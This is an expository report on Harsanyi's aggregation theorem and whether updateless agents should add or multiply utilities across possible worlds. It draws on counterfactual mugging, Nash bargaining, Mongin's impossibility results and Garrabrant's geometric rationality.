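# Harsanyi's aggregation theorem and geometric aggregation of utilities across possible worlds

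## Possible worlds as parties to one decision

Harsanyi's aggregation theorem is a result in social choice theory, the study of how to combine individuals' preferences into group preferences. *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility* (Harsanyi, 1955) considers a society whose members have coherent preferences about risky prospects. If the society's own preferences are coherent in the same way, and match its members' preferences whenever they all agree, then it must rank its options by a weighted sum of the members' utilities.

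An agent that does not know which of several possible worlds it inhabits must still decide what to do in each of them, and a plan that turns out well in one world may turn out badly in another. Some decision theorists treat the worlds, or rival hypotheses about which world is actual, as the members of a group, and the agent as the group. In this report, "part" means anything in the role of a member, and "whole" means the agent or society formed from the parts. On this reading, Harsanyi's theorem implies that the agent should add up how well a plan does in each world, though a few recent authors prefer to multiply.

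### Lotteries and utilities

A lottery, in decision theory, is a probability distribution over outcomes. A sure thing counts as one too, with all the probability on a single outcome. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that if an agent's preferences between lotteries meet four conditions, one can attach numbers to the outcomes so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected number. The numbers are the agent's VNM utilities, and the conditions are the VNM axioms:

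- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if the agent finds X at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, it finds X at least as good as Z.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then at some probability it is indifferent between Y and a gamble that yields either X or Z.
- Independence: the agent prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a given chance of X, and otherwise Z, to the same chance of Y, and otherwise Z, whatever Z is.

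Suppose someone is indifferent between a week in Rome for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance of a month in Japan and a 30% chance of staying home. If staying home has utility 0 and Japan has utility 1, Rome has utility 0.7. If home has utility 20 and Japan 120, Rome has 90, and these numbers predict the same choices. A person's choices therefore fix a VNM utility function only up to its scale and zero point, because multiplying every utility by the same positive constant, or adding the same constant to all of them, doesn't change which choices it predicts. Rome lies 70% of the way from home to Japan on every permissible scale, but the ratio of Rome's utility to home's is meaningless because it depends on the zero point. VNM utility also reflects attitudes to risk, so it need not match how strongly someone values each outcome when no risk is involved, as *On The Independence Axiom* (2026),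 an essay on the web forum LessWrong, argues.

Independence is the most disputed of the four axioms, and the best-known problem for it is the Allais paradox. Offered a choice between a sure €1 million and a gamble with an 89% chance of €1 million, a 10% chance of €5 million and a 1% chance of nothing, most people take the sure million. Offered a choice between an 11% chance of €1 million and a 10% chance of €5 million, most take the chance of €5 million. But the second pair of options is the first pair with an 89% chance of €1 million replaced by an 89% chance of nothing in both options. If u is the person's utility function, the first choice requires that 0.11·u(€1m) exceed 0.10·u(€5m) + 0.01·u(€0), and the second requires the reverse, so no utility function fits both choices. According to *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory*, the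 standard objection to independence as a requirement of rationality is that preferences like these seem perfectly rational.

### Choosing once for every world

Vladimir Nesov (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging*, described a case in which the sensible plan to make in advance conflicts with the sensible act when the time comes. Omega, an imaginary predictor that is always right and honest, tosses a fair coin and asks the agent for $100 if it lands tails. If it lands heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have handed over the $100 on tails. The coin has landed tails, and the agent must decide whether to hand over the $100.

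An agent that updates in the ordinary way now gives heads a probability of zero. Paying costs $100 and brings in nothing, so it refuses. Before the toss, the same agent would have worked out that being disposed to pay is worth

0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950,

against nothing for being disposed to refuse, and would gladly have signed a contract binding itself to pay. Some of Nesov's readers replied that on tails the game is over and the money buys nothing. That is true of the tails world. The question is whether the tails world is the only one that should count.

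An updateless agent counts both. It chooses a policy, which is a rule assigning an action to every observation it might make, and it judges each policy by the probabilities it held before observing anything, its prior. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the procedure in two steps. First the agent computes, for every policy f,

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E),

where the sum runs over possible histories E, M(f, E) is the probability of E if the agent follows f, and U(E) is the utility of E. Then it finds the policy with the highest total and, on receiving an observation, looks up what that policy prescribes. The observation selects an entry from the policy and has no say in which policy is best. Faced with Omega, the agent pays.

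An agent that uses its prior to evaluate each action as it comes up can do worse than one that chooses a whole policy. *Updateless Decision Theory*, an entry in the LessWrong wiki, gives an example. Someone tosses a coin, shows it to the agent and offers a choice of $10 or $20, but pays nothing if the agent would have chosen differently on seeing the other side. An agent that chooses its action for heads separately from its action for tails can get stuck at $10 if it expects to choose $10 on the other side. An agent that compares complete policies takes the $20, because choosing $20 on both sides yields $20 in each world, choosing $10 on both yields $10 in each, and the two mixed policies yield nothing in either.

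A policy can be written as a list of payoffs, one for each world. In Nesov's problem, paying is (−100, 10,000), with tails first, and refusing is (0, 0). One of Nesov's readers proposed a second predictor, No-mega, who gives $10,000 to exactly those agents who would have refused Omega. With the worlds ordered as No-mega, Omega with tails, and Omega with heads, paying becomes (0, −100, 10,000) and refusing becomes (10,000, 0, 0). If the prior gives No-mega a probability p, paying has an expected value of 4,950(1 − p) and refusing has an expected value of 10,000p, so the agent should adopt the policy of paying as long as p is below about 0.33. An updateless agent never replaces its prior with a better-informed one, so its decisions are only as good as that prior.

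Since a possible world has no preferences of its own, we assign it a ranking of policies based only on how things go in that world. In the $10-or-$20 game, the heads and tails worlds have the same ranking. In counterfactual mugging, the rankings differ because refusing is better by $100 in the tails world, while paying is better by $10,000 in the heads world. A single policy has to apply in both worlds, much as a society has to choose one law for citizens who want different things.

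This picture gives a reason to doubt the independence axiom. Wei Dai, in *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence* (2009), took the axiom to mean that what an agent prefers in one possible world should not depend on what happens in the others, since only one of them is actual. Dai accepted this for uncertainty about which world is actual, but doubted it for uncertainty about one's own location within a world. If someone copies you in your sleep, and you want at least one of the two copies to get a vaccine that works, then the better vaccine for you depends on which one your copy gets. Nesov replied that the problem is not limited to copies, because "possible worlds can trade with each other". Suppose history forks at a coin toss, and an agent with its own goal arises on each branch. Each agent can produce either 6 units of what it values or 10 units of what the other values. Before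 the fork, the expected output for each goal is 3 units if both agents work for themselves and 5 if they work for each other.

The exchange gives a good reason to evaluate the branches together, but no reason to multiply their utilities. Both goals do better under the exchange, so it also raises any sum that gives them positive weights, and Nesov's $4,950 is an ordinary weighted sum.

In *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), the post from which updateless decision theory grew, Wei Dai left open how to aggregate utilities across possible worlds. Dai modelled each world as a computer program and applied the agent's utility function to the whole list of histories that the programs would produce. In general this could be any function of the list, but if the agent cares about each program separately from the rest, it reduces to a probability-weighted sum of utilities.

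### Adding and multiplying

The two candidates are the arithmetic and the geometric mean. Suppose a policy pays x₁, x₂, …, xₙ in n worlds with probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ. The arithmetic mean is

p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + pₙxₙ,

which is the expected payoff. The geometric mean is

x₁^p₁ × x₂^p₂ × … × xₙ^pₙ,

with the probabilities as exponents, and it makes sense only when no payoff is negative. With two equally likely worlds it is the square root of the product of the two payoffs, and since a larger product always has a larger square root, maximizing the geometric mean comes to the same thing as maximizing the product.

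Take two equally likely worlds and three policies:

| Payoffs (world 1, world 2) | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (10, 0) | 5 | 0 |
| (6, 3) | 4.5 | 4.24 |
| (4, 4) | 4 | 4 |

The policy that ranks first by the arithmetic mean ranks last by the geometric mean. But a geometric agent prefers (6, 3) to (4, 4), so it is not simply an egalitarian. It compares payoffs by proportion. Moving from (4, 4) to (6, 3) multiplies the payoff in world 1 by 1.5 and the payoff in world 2 by 0.75, and the product, 1.125, is greater than 1. An arithmetic agent makes the same move because it gains 2 in one world and loses 1 in the other.

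The rules differ most when a policy gives some world zero utility. If the probability of world 2 falls to 1%, the arithmetic mean of (10, 0) rises to 9.9, but the geometric mean stays at 0. A policy that gives zero utility to any world with positive probability has a geometric mean of 0, however unlikely that world is.

The choice of mean can change the decision in counterfactual mugging. In Dai's version of the puzzle, the agent has only $100. Paying leaves it with $0 in the world where Omega asks and $10,100 in the other, while refusing leaves it with $100 in both. The arithmetic mean is $5,050 for paying and $100 for refusing, but the geometric mean is $0 for paying and $100 for refusing. An updateless agent that multiplied dollar balances would therefore keep its money. If the agent started with $1,000, paying would leave it with $900 or $11,000. The geometric mean of those balances is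 about $3,146, well above the $1,000 from refusing, so the agent would pay. VNM utilities lack the natural zero and common unit that dollar balances have.

### Where the question came from

In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), Nash asked what two parties with different interests should agree on, and derived from a few general assumptions that they should maximize the product of their gains. Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, describes the set-up as a set of pairs of VNM utilities that the two could reach by agreement, plus a status quo point from which to measure gains. Five years after Nash, Harsanyi asked what a whole society should prefer and arrived at a sum of individual utilities instead of a product.

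In Dai's post of August 2009, an agent has to provide for several worlds at once. In the 2022 essay series *Geometric Rationality*, Scott Garrabrant grouped Nash's bargaining solution with several techniques from betting and learning as ways of maximizing a geometric mean. The last essay, *Local Memes Against Geometric Rationality*, connects this with updatelessness. Garrabrant argues there that counterfactual mugging shows that stable preferences cannot follow Bayesian updating, and that the case for having a utility function at all depends on preferences following it. The essay acknowledges that much remains to be worked out, and summarizes the series' repeated message as "Maybe instead of adding, you should multiply". In *Geometric UDT*, Abram Demski (2025) turned the idea into a specific rule for updateless agents, a Nash bargain between the agent's hypotheses. Demski maintains that the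 resulting agent still satisfies the VNM axioms, unlike Garrabrant's.

Garrabrant and Demski, then, must depart from Harsanyi at a different point. An agent that accepts all the premises of his theorem has to add utilities. Which premise would an agent have to reject to multiply them instead?

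## What Harsanyi's theorem assumes and what it proves

Take a finite set of outcomes and n parts. Every part, and the whole as well, has preferences between lotteries over those outcomes. Harsanyi's theorem has three premises:

1. Each part's preferences satisfy the VNM axioms.
2. The whole's preferences satisfy the VNM axioms.
3. If every part is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the whole.

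Economists call the third premise Pareto indifference. It is a weak form of ex ante Pareto, where "ex ante" means that the parts' agreement is about lotteries whose outcomes are not yet known.

Now choose any VNM utility function for each part and for the whole. Write Uᵢ(p) for part i's expected utility from lottery p, and W(p) for the whole's. The conclusion, in the form that Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, give it, is that there are numbers a₁, …, aₙ and b, the same for every lottery, with

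W(p) = a₁U₁(p) + a₂U₂(p) + … + aₙUₙ(p) + b.

The constant b has no effect on the ranking. The weights a₁, …, aₙ do all the work.

Four outcomes and two parts are enough to see why the premises lead to addition:

| Outcome | Utility for part 1 | Utility for part 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 10 |
| C | 10 | 10 |
| D | 0 | 0 |

A fair coin toss between A and B gives each part an expected utility of 5, and so does a fair coin toss between C and D. Both parts are therefore indifferent between the two tosses, and by the third premise the whole is too. The whole satisfies the VNM axioms, so its utility for a toss is the average of its utilities for the two results. Hence W(A) + W(B) = W(C) + W(D). Setting W(D) to 0 gives W(C) = W(A) + W(B), so the value of satisfying both parts is the sum of the values of satisfying each alone. In *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*,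 Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) build an informal proof of the full theorem on a similar comparison, between a gamble in which either both people get their preferred fruit or neither does and a gamble in which exactly one of them does.

### The proof in three steps

Step 1 uses only the parts' own coherence. Expected utility is an average weighted by probability, so mixing two lotteries mixes part i's expected utilities in the same proportions:

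Uᵢ(λp + (1 − λ)q) = λUᵢ(p) + (1 − λ)Uᵢ(q).

Every lottery therefore has a list of expected utilities, one for each part. These lists form a convex set, meaning that the straight line between any two points in the set stays inside it. In the example, the set is a square with corners at (0, 0), (10, 0), (10, 10) and (0, 10).

Step 2 uses Pareto indifference. Two lotteries with the same list leave every part indifferent, so the whole must be indifferent too. The whole's ranking of lotteries therefore depends only on their lists. d'Aspremont and Mongin's *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* calls this property welfarism and derives it from a neutrality condition somewhat stronger than Pareto indifference, before bringing in the whole's attitude to risk.

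Nothing has been added up yet. A whole could get this far and rank lists by their sum, their smallest entry or their product. The product of expected utilities is 25 for both coin tosses in the example, as Pareto indifference requires. (The expected product, which multiplies within each outcome before averaging, is 0 for the toss between A and B and 50 for the toss between C and D, so it already fails here.)

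Step 3 uses the whole's own coherence, and above all independence. Suppose p has the list x and q has the list y. By step 1, a mixture of the two lotteries has the list λx + (1 − λ)y. By the VNM axioms, the whole's utility for that mixture is λW(p) + (1 − λ)W(q). So if f(x) stands for the whole's utility for any lottery with list x,

f(λx + (1 − λ)y) = λf(x) + (1 − λ)f(y).

On a convex set, the only functions that behave like this are weighted sums plus a constant.

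The product of expected utilities fails at this step. An agent that satisfies independence and is indifferent between A and B is also indifferent between either of them and any lottery over the two. But the product is 0 for A, 0 for B, and 25 for a coin toss between them. On the square, the lists that such an agent ranks equally lie on straight, parallel lines, whereas the lists with a product of 9, for example, lie on a curve.

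Hänni (2023), in *Harsányi's Utilitarian Theorem*, fills in the algebra with a short argument for finitely many outcomes. If there are m outcomes, each part's utilities form a vector of m numbers, one per outcome, and the whole's utilities form a vector w. This w equals a linear combination of the parts' vectors and the constant vector (1, 1, …, 1), plus a vector r that is perpendicular to all of them. Hänni then takes the lottery that gives each outcome probability 1/m and adds a small multiple εr to its probabilities.

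Since r is perpendicular to the constant vector, its entries sum to zero, and for small enough ε the new numbers are still probabilities. Since r is perpendicular to every part's vector, no part's expected utility has changed. By Pareto indifference, the whole's expected utility can't have changed either. Its change is ε times the squared length of r, so r must be zero, and w is a weighted sum of the parts' utilities plus a constant.

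### Signs, sizes and scales

Pareto indifference does not guarantee positive weights. As Hänni points out, a whole that minimized the sum of the parts' utilities would also be indifferent whenever all the parts were. Stronger Pareto conditions rule this out. If the whole finds p at least as good as q whenever every part does, the weights can all be chosen to be zero or more. Strong Pareto adds that the whole strictly prefers p if at least one of those parts does, and the weights can then all be chosen to be positive.

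The theorem proves that suitable weights exist, but sometimes several sets of weights describe the same preferences. Suppose part 3's utility is always the sum of the other two, and the whole maximizes U₁ + U₂ + U₃. This is the same as maximizing 3U₁ + 3U₂ − U₃, which seems to count part 3 negatively. Fleurbaey and Mongin use a similar example to show that one can choose a negative weight even under Strong Pareto. For given utility functions, the weights are unique if each part has a preference between some pair of lotteries between which all the other parts are indifferent.

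Even when the weights are unique, the theorem does not determine their sizes. One whole may give both parts a weight of 1 and another may give the first part a thousand times the weight of the second, and both satisfy every premise. "Equal weights" has no meaning until the utility scales are fixed, because doubling all of the first part's utilities and halving its weight changes no choice. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk can therefore build the weights into the scales and write the result as a plain sum.

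Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, start from Harsanyi's theorem and add axioms that fix the weights. They require the whole to treat the parts alike, and they limit how much the ranking may depend on unavailable options or on options being added to or removed from the menu. The resulting rule rescales each part's utilities so that its worst option has utility 0 and its best has utility 1, then adds them up. One version takes the best and worst options from the menu, and the other takes them from everything possible in the setting. In the menu version, adding an option that some part prefers to everything else on the menu can change that part's weight relative to the others.

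The freedom to choose a scale causes a confusion about products. Let vᵢ = e^(Uᵢ), which is larger exactly when part i's expected utility is larger. Then

v₁^a₁ × v₂^a₂ × … × vₙ^aₙ = e^(a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ),

so a whole that obeys Harsanyi's theorem to the letter can be said to maximize a product. Fleurbaey and Mongin attribute the general point to John Weymark: the formula is a sum only because VNM utilities are the numbers one has chosen to represent the parts' preferences. Amartya Sen had a related complaint, that nothing shows VNM utilities to be measures of welfare. Fleurbaey and Mongin reply by imagining an observer who already ranks riskless options by total welfare. If that ranking extends to lotteries in a way that satisfies the VNM axioms and Pareto indifference, then, under some technical conditions, the welfare numbers must themselves be VNM utilities.

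*Total utilitarianism is fine*, a forum post, rejects geometric rationality on similar grounds. The post argues that if the parts are cautious, their VNM utilities already reflect that caution, and taking logarithms of some other quantity only relabels the same preferences. This is a fair objection to a rule that multiplies money or another raw quantity and is presented as an alternative to expected utility, but it doesn't apply to a rule that multiplies VNM expected utilities. In the four-outcome example, that rule ranks a coin toss between A and B strictly above either A or B alone, which no weighted sum does.

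### Worlds in place of people

The theorem applies to an updateless agent if the outcomes are the deterministic policies the agent could follow and the lotteries are randomized policies, in which the agent picks a complete policy by chance and then sticks to it. Each world s has its own ranking of these policies, given by Uₛ(p), the agent's expected utility from policy p if s is the actual world. Pareto indifference then requires only that the agent be indifferent between two policies that are equally good in every world. If the agent's ranking of randomized policies also satisfies the VNM axioms, the agent must maximize a fixed weighted sum of the Uₛ.

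Step 1 requires the random draw to happen before any predictor reacts to the policy. If Omega instead rewarded every agent whose probability of paying was above one half, expected utility in the heads world would jump at one half instead of rising linearly with that probability. The agent's mixtures of policies would then not be lotteries in the sense the theorem needs.

If an agent measures utility in the same unit in every world, the obvious candidate for the weight aₛ is the prior probability of s. But each weight is a probability multiplied by a scale, and the agent's choices reveal only the product. Mongin states the general result in *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, for utilities that may vary from one state of the world to the next. If probabilities pₛ and utilities vₛ represent an agent's preferences, then so do any other probabilities qₛ that give zero to the same states, paired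 with the utilities (pₛ/qₛ)vₛ.

In counterfactual mugging, an agent's choices do not determine its probabilities separately from how much it cares about each world. Suppose one agent thinks the coin is fair and cares equally about a dollar in either world, while a second thinks tails is nine times as likely as heads but cares nine times as much about a dollar in the heads world. If a policy pays x dollars on tails and y dollars on heads, the first agent values it at 0.5x + 0.5y and the second at 0.9x + 0.1 × 9y = 0.9x + 0.9y. The second value is 1.8 times the first for every policy, so the two agents always choose alike. The decision to pay Omega, taken alone, shows only that a dollar in the heads world has more than a hundredth of the weight of a dollar in the tails world.

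So identifying an agent's honest prior, the one it actually holds, requires something besides its choices between policies. The usual approach is to assume the agent values an outcome equally in every world. Mongin notes that even when preferences fit this assumption, infinitely many other combinations of probabilities and world-dependent utilities represent them. Another method, due to Karni, Schmeidler and Vind, uses both the agent's actual preferences and those it would have if its probabilities were some stated q. This separates utilities from beliefs, but Mongin observes that an agent may find it meaningless to ask what it would prefer with someone else's probabilities.

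### An easier theorem that proves less

A simpler result, easily mistaken for Harsanyi's, also ends in a weighted sum. Let S be a convex set of lists of utilities, and let x be a Pareto-optimal point of S, meaning that nothing in S is better for one part without being worse for another. The lists that are better than x for every part form a second convex set, which doesn't overlap with S. Because both sets are convex, a hyperplane (a line when there are two parts) separates them. This hyperplane passes through x and is called a supporting hyperplane of S. Its slope gives nonnegative weights for which x has the highest weighted sum in S.

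In statistics, the complete class theorems that go back to Abraham Wald apply this idea to decisions under uncertainty. A policy is dominated if some other policy is at least as good in every world and better in at least one. If there are finitely many worlds and policies can be randomized, every undominated policy maximizes expected utility for some prior.

That sounds like a proof that a sensible agent must add. It isn't, because the weights depend on S as well as on x. Take two menus:

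- In the first, the best available lists run in a straight line from (10, 0) to (0, 10). The largest product is at (5, 5), which maximizes the sum with weights 1 and 1.
- In the second, they run from (20, 0) to (0, 10). The largest product is at (10, 5), which maximizes the sum with weights 1 and 2.

An agent that multiplies expected utilities makes both choices. Each choice is optimal for some weighted sum, but no single pair of weights fits both. An agent with weights 1 and 1 would choose (20, 0) from the second menu. The supporting hyperplane theorem applies to each choice separately, while Harsanyi's theorem requires one set of weights for all of them. From a single choice, an observer can always mistake a geometric agent for an ordinary expected utility maximizer with an unusual prior.

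The two agents also differ in whether they have a single best point. On a straight frontier like these, weights that make a point in the middle optimal for a linear agent make every other point on the line optimal too, so it is indifferent among them. The agent that multiplies prefers one point to all the others.

*Total utilitarianism is fine* correctly separates the two theorems, then names Pareto indifference as the extra assumption that turns the weaker one into Harsanyi's. But Pareto indifference is not enough, because the product of expected utilities also satisfies it. The post's argument also needs the unstated assumption that the group values a lottery at the probability-weighted average of its values for the outcomes, which depends on the independence axiom.

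### What each premise holds back

Each premise about the whole excludes some aggregation rules that satisfy the others. Without completeness, the whole can keep a range of sets of weights and prefer p to q only when every set in the range favours p. At the extreme, it prefers p only when no part prefers q. It then has no preference between paying and refusing in counterfactual mugging, because the two worlds disagree. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon studied aggregation for parts whose own preferences are incomplete. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) characterizes rules that respect forms of unanimity that their rules can fail to respect.

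Without transitivity, the whole can follow majority rule and prefer p to q whenever most parts do. This rule satisfies Pareto indifference. It also satisfies independence, because mixing both lotteries with a third doesn't change any part's preference between them. But majority preferences can form a cycle. If the parts are three worlds and three policies give them utilities (3, 2, 1), (1, 3, 2) and (2, 1, 3), the second policy beats the first, the first beats the third and the third beats the second, each by two worlds to one.

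Without continuity, the whole can have strict priorities. For example, it might maximize expected utility in the most probable world and use the next most probable world only to break ties. Ordinary weights can't reproduce this, because the first world's weight would have to be infinitely larger than the second's.

If the group's preferences don't have to satisfy independence, the group can maximize the product of its members' expected utilities, or the smallest of them. If Pareto indifference is dropped instead, the group can have any VNM utility function, including the product of its members' utilities, whose expected value it would then maximize.

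*On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (Nascimento 2025) shows that a small breach of Pareto allows only a small departure from addition. Suppose the whole has VNM preferences and, whenever every part finds p at least as good as q, the whole rates p at most ε below q. Then some weighted sum, plus a constant, stays within ε/2 of the whole's utility everywhere. For the four outcomes above, the expected product runs from 0 to 100, and it is 50 lower for the toss between A and B than for the toss between C and D, although every part is indifferent between the tosses. Here ε is 50, and the closest weighted sum plus a constant is 5U₁ + 5U₂ − 25, which is off by exactly 25 at each of the four outcomes.

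### When the parts themselves violate the axioms

The premise about the parts gets less attention, perhaps because it looks like a harmless idealization. Peter Diamond's 1967 objection to Harsanyi helps show what depends on it. When two people have an equal claim to a good that only one of them can have, many people think it better to toss a coin for it than to hand it to one of them. But a whole that satisfies the theorem's premises and is indifferent about who gets the good must also be indifferent between tossing the coin and giving the good to either person outright.

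Now suppose the parts have other attitudes to risk, while the whole still adds up how much each part values its prospects. If both parts value a chance p of the good at p² times the value of having it, a form of caution that rank-dependent theories of choice allow, the toss is worth ¼ + ¼ = ½. Giving the good to either part outright is worth 1, so the whole prefers that to the toss. If each part instead values a half chance at 0.6 of the good, the toss is worth 1.2 and the whole prefers to toss. In both cases the whole is indifferent between the two gifts but not between a gift and a toss, which violates independence. So adding up the parts' valuations guarantees independence for the whole only if the parts satisfy independence themselves.

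Diamond's preference for tossing a coin over giving the good to one person outright is compatible with ex ante Pareto only if the group dislikes inequality more than its members dislike risk. Suppose $100 is at stake between two people. Each finds the coin toss exactly as good as a sure $c, and the group finds giving one person the $100 exactly as good as giving both of them $e. By ex ante Pareto, the toss is as good as giving both of them $c, so it is better than the outright gift when c is greater than e. A rank-dependent theory therefore makes Diamond's preference harder to defend if people are cautious, because the more cautious they are, the more averse to inequality the group has to be. The preference is easier to defend on a theory where each extra bit of chance is worth less than the one before. A half chance is then worth more than half the good, so even a group with no aversion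 to inequality prefers the toss.

Relaxing the premise that the parts maximize expected utility can also leave no acceptable way to aggregate. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, cites results by Gajdos, Tallon and Vergnaud and by Zuber, who found that without this premise the whole's preferences cannot both be even mildly rational and respect Pareto, even if all the parts hold the same beliefs. The premise is not very restrictive for possible worlds, because a theorist who assigns their rankings can use expected utility.

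### When the parts disagree about probabilities

The theorem assumes lotteries whose probabilities every part accepts. It fails when the parts disagree about the probabilities, as people who bet on elections or the climate do. In *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, Mongin (1995) asked whether the whole can maximize expected utility when each part does so by its own subjective probabilities. If the parts differ enough in both beliefs and utilities, weak forms of Pareto force the whole to copy a single part, a dictator, and no whole that maximizes expected utility can satisfy Strong Pareto.

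Two parts are enough to see the reason. In each state of the world s, the whole's probability times its utility function has to equal

a₁p₁(s)u₁ + a₂p₂(s)u₂,

up to a constant, where p₁(s) and p₂(s) are the parts' probabilities for that state. For the whole to have the same utility function in every state, the ratio of a₁p₁(s) to a₂p₂(s) must be the same in every state. If u₁ and u₂ really differ, that happens only when p₁ and p₂ are equal or when one of the weights is zero.

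Rival hypotheses about which world is actual necessarily disagree about probabilities, but they can still be treated as parts if the agent has a single utility function. If u₁ and u₂ are the same, the condition above only makes the whole's probabilities a weighted average of the parts', which is what a Bayesian does with a prior over hypotheses. If the agent's values vary from world to world, the whole can have world-dependent utilities as well, and Mongin's *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts* shows that the impossibility then disappears and the weighted sum holds again. However, as in the earlier discussion of worlds, the agent's choices then no longer identify its probabilities.

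When people have separate beliefs and values, the Pareto condition is usually considered too strong. In Dietrich's example, two gentlemen are deciding whether to fight a duel, and each thinks he has an 85% chance of winning. The first assigns a utility of 1 to winning and −5 to losing, the second assigns 1 to winning and 0 to losing, and both assign 0 to not fighting. The duel then has an expected utility of 0.1 for the first and 0.85 for the second, so both want to fight. They agree only because at least one of them is badly wrong about his chances, which Mongin named spurious unanimity. If the group averages both their utilities and their probabilities, it values the duel at −0.75 and rejects it, although both men want it.

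Pivato and Tchouante (2024), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, repair the theorem by applying Pareto only to bets for which differences in belief hardly matter. For example, if two people have very different but smooth forecasts of tomorrow's noon temperature, they will both give a probability of about one half to the event that its tenth decimal digit is even. Their probabilities get closer for digits further along. Pareto, restricted to such bets in the limit, again makes the whole's utility for outcomes a weighted sum of the parts' utilities, but it doesn't constrain the whole's beliefs. An earlier repair by Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler applied Pareto to events to which the parts assign exactly the same probability, and it also forced the whole's beliefs to be a weighted average of the parts' beliefs. Pivato and Tchouante object that people may give an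 event the same probability only because each lacks information the other has.

Their version allows the parts and the whole many attitudes to uncertainty that expected utility theory forbids, but it still needs independence on bets of this special kind to derive addition. Every preference they consider follows expected utility on these bets, and so satisfies independence there. An agent that multiplies expected utilities does not.

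Dietrich keeps Pareto only when the parts agree on every probability, and adds that when everyone learns the same fact, the whole's new preferences must be its old ones conditional on that fact. With three or more states and a continuity condition, only one family of rules satisfies these conditions. In these rules, the whole's utility is a weighted sum of the parts' utilities, and its probabilities are proportional to a weighted geometric mean of the parts' probabilities.

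The duel shows how arithmetic and geometric averaging differ. There are three states: the first man is stronger, the second is stronger, or the second has a better weapon. The first man gives them probabilities of 0.85, 0.05 and 0.1, and the second gives them 0.15, 0.15 and 0.7. Both then learn that the weapons are equal. If the whole averages their probabilities arithmetically, averaging before the update gives the first man an 83% chance of winning, while averaging after it gives him 72%. The duel is worth fighting at 83% but not at 72%. Geometric averaging gives 80% whether it is done before or after the update.

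So a geometric mean of probabilities can follow from premises close to Harsanyi's, but the utilities are still added. The learning requirement is also harder to justify for an updateless agent, which doesn't revise its preferences when it learns something. Dietrich briefly considers pooling the parts' values geometrically too, and writes that such a rule would keep expected utility and Bayesian updating but become "radically non-Paretian".

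## Multiplying expected utilities: giving up independence

Garrabrant drops the premise that the whole satisfies independence. The parts still satisfy the VNM axioms, and the whole's ranking still depends only on their expected utilities, but it no longer has to follow a weighted sum of them.

### A geometric mean of arithmetic means

Garrabrant calls a ranking of lotteries geometrically rational if there are utility functions with values between 0 and 1, and probabilities w₁, …, wₙ attached to them, such that the ranking always favours the lottery with the higher value of

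G(p) = U₁(p)^w₁ × U₂(p)^w₂ × … × Uₙ(p)^wₙ.

As before, Uᵢ(p) is part i's expected utility from lottery p. The formula takes the geometric mean of these expected utilities over the parts. For an updateless agent whose parts are possible worlds, the natural exponents are the worlds' prior probabilities. Garrabrant proposed the definition for comparison with the VNM theorem and did not think it was good enough for general use.

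If one utility function has probability 1, G(p) is its expected value. Ordinary expected utility maximizers are therefore also geometrically rational, at least when there are finitely many outcomes, because their utilities can then be rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

It matters that the geometric mean runs over parts and not over outcomes. Suppose an agent has a single utility function u and ranks lotteries by the geometric mean of u over the outcomes. The logarithm of that mean is the expected value of log u, so the agent is maximizing expected utility after all, with log u as its utility function. Kelly betting, which sizes bets so as to maximize the geometric mean of one's future wealth, works like this. *The Geometric Expectation*, one of Garrabrant's essays from 2022, groups it with Nash bargaining because both maximize an expected logarithm, but only Nash bargaining conflicts with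 independence. (If ruin is possible, the Kelly bettor does violate continuity, because any chance of ending up with nothing brings the geometric mean down to zero.)

G assigns every lottery a number, so its ranking is complete and transitive, as Harsanyi's theorem requires. The ranking is also continuous, at least with finitely many parts. As one lottery is gradually mixed into another, every part's expected utility changes smoothly, so G passes through every value in between.

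If all expected utilities are positive, raising one part's expected utility without lowering any other's always raises G, so even Strong Pareto holds. It can fail when some part's expected utility is zero. With two parts, the lists (0, 0.5) and (0, 0.9) both have a product of 0, so the whole is indifferent between them, although the second part prefers the latter and the first is indifferent. If every part strictly prefers one lottery to another, the whole does too, because each part's expected utility from the preferred lottery is then positive.

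That leaves independence.

### Alice and Bob

Garrabrant's example is a married couple deciding where to spend the rest of their lives. Alice would rather live in Atlanta and Bob would rather live in Boston. Bob's preference is stronger, so if these were the only options, they would move to Boston. Then Bob hears of a job in California, which he'd like much better than either city. To Alice, California is about as good as Boston. They think there is an 80% chance that he will get the offer, in which case they will go. They decide to move to Atlanta if he doesn't get it, because Bob already does very well in the 80% of cases where they go to California.

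The story is Garrabrant's, but the numbers below are only illustrative. Atlanta has a utility of 0.2 for Bob and 0.8 for Alice, Boston has 0.8 and 0.3, and California has 1 and 0.3. Bob and Alice have equal weights, so comparing products gives the same ranking as comparing geometric means.

| Plan | Bob | Alice | Product | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Atlanta | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 1.0 |
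| Boston | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 1.1 |
| 80% California, otherwise Atlanta | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.336 | 1.24 |
| 80% California, otherwise Boston | 0.96 | 0.30 | 0.288 | 1.26 |

The product ranks Boston above Atlanta, but it ranks "California, otherwise Atlanta" above "California, otherwise Boston". The two plans differ only in what happens in the remaining 20% of cases, so the couple violates independence. The sum never reverses the ranking, because Boston leads by 0.1 when the choice is between the two cities and by 0.02 when that choice matters only 20% of the time. Other fixed weights might put Atlanta ahead, but they would do so in both cases.

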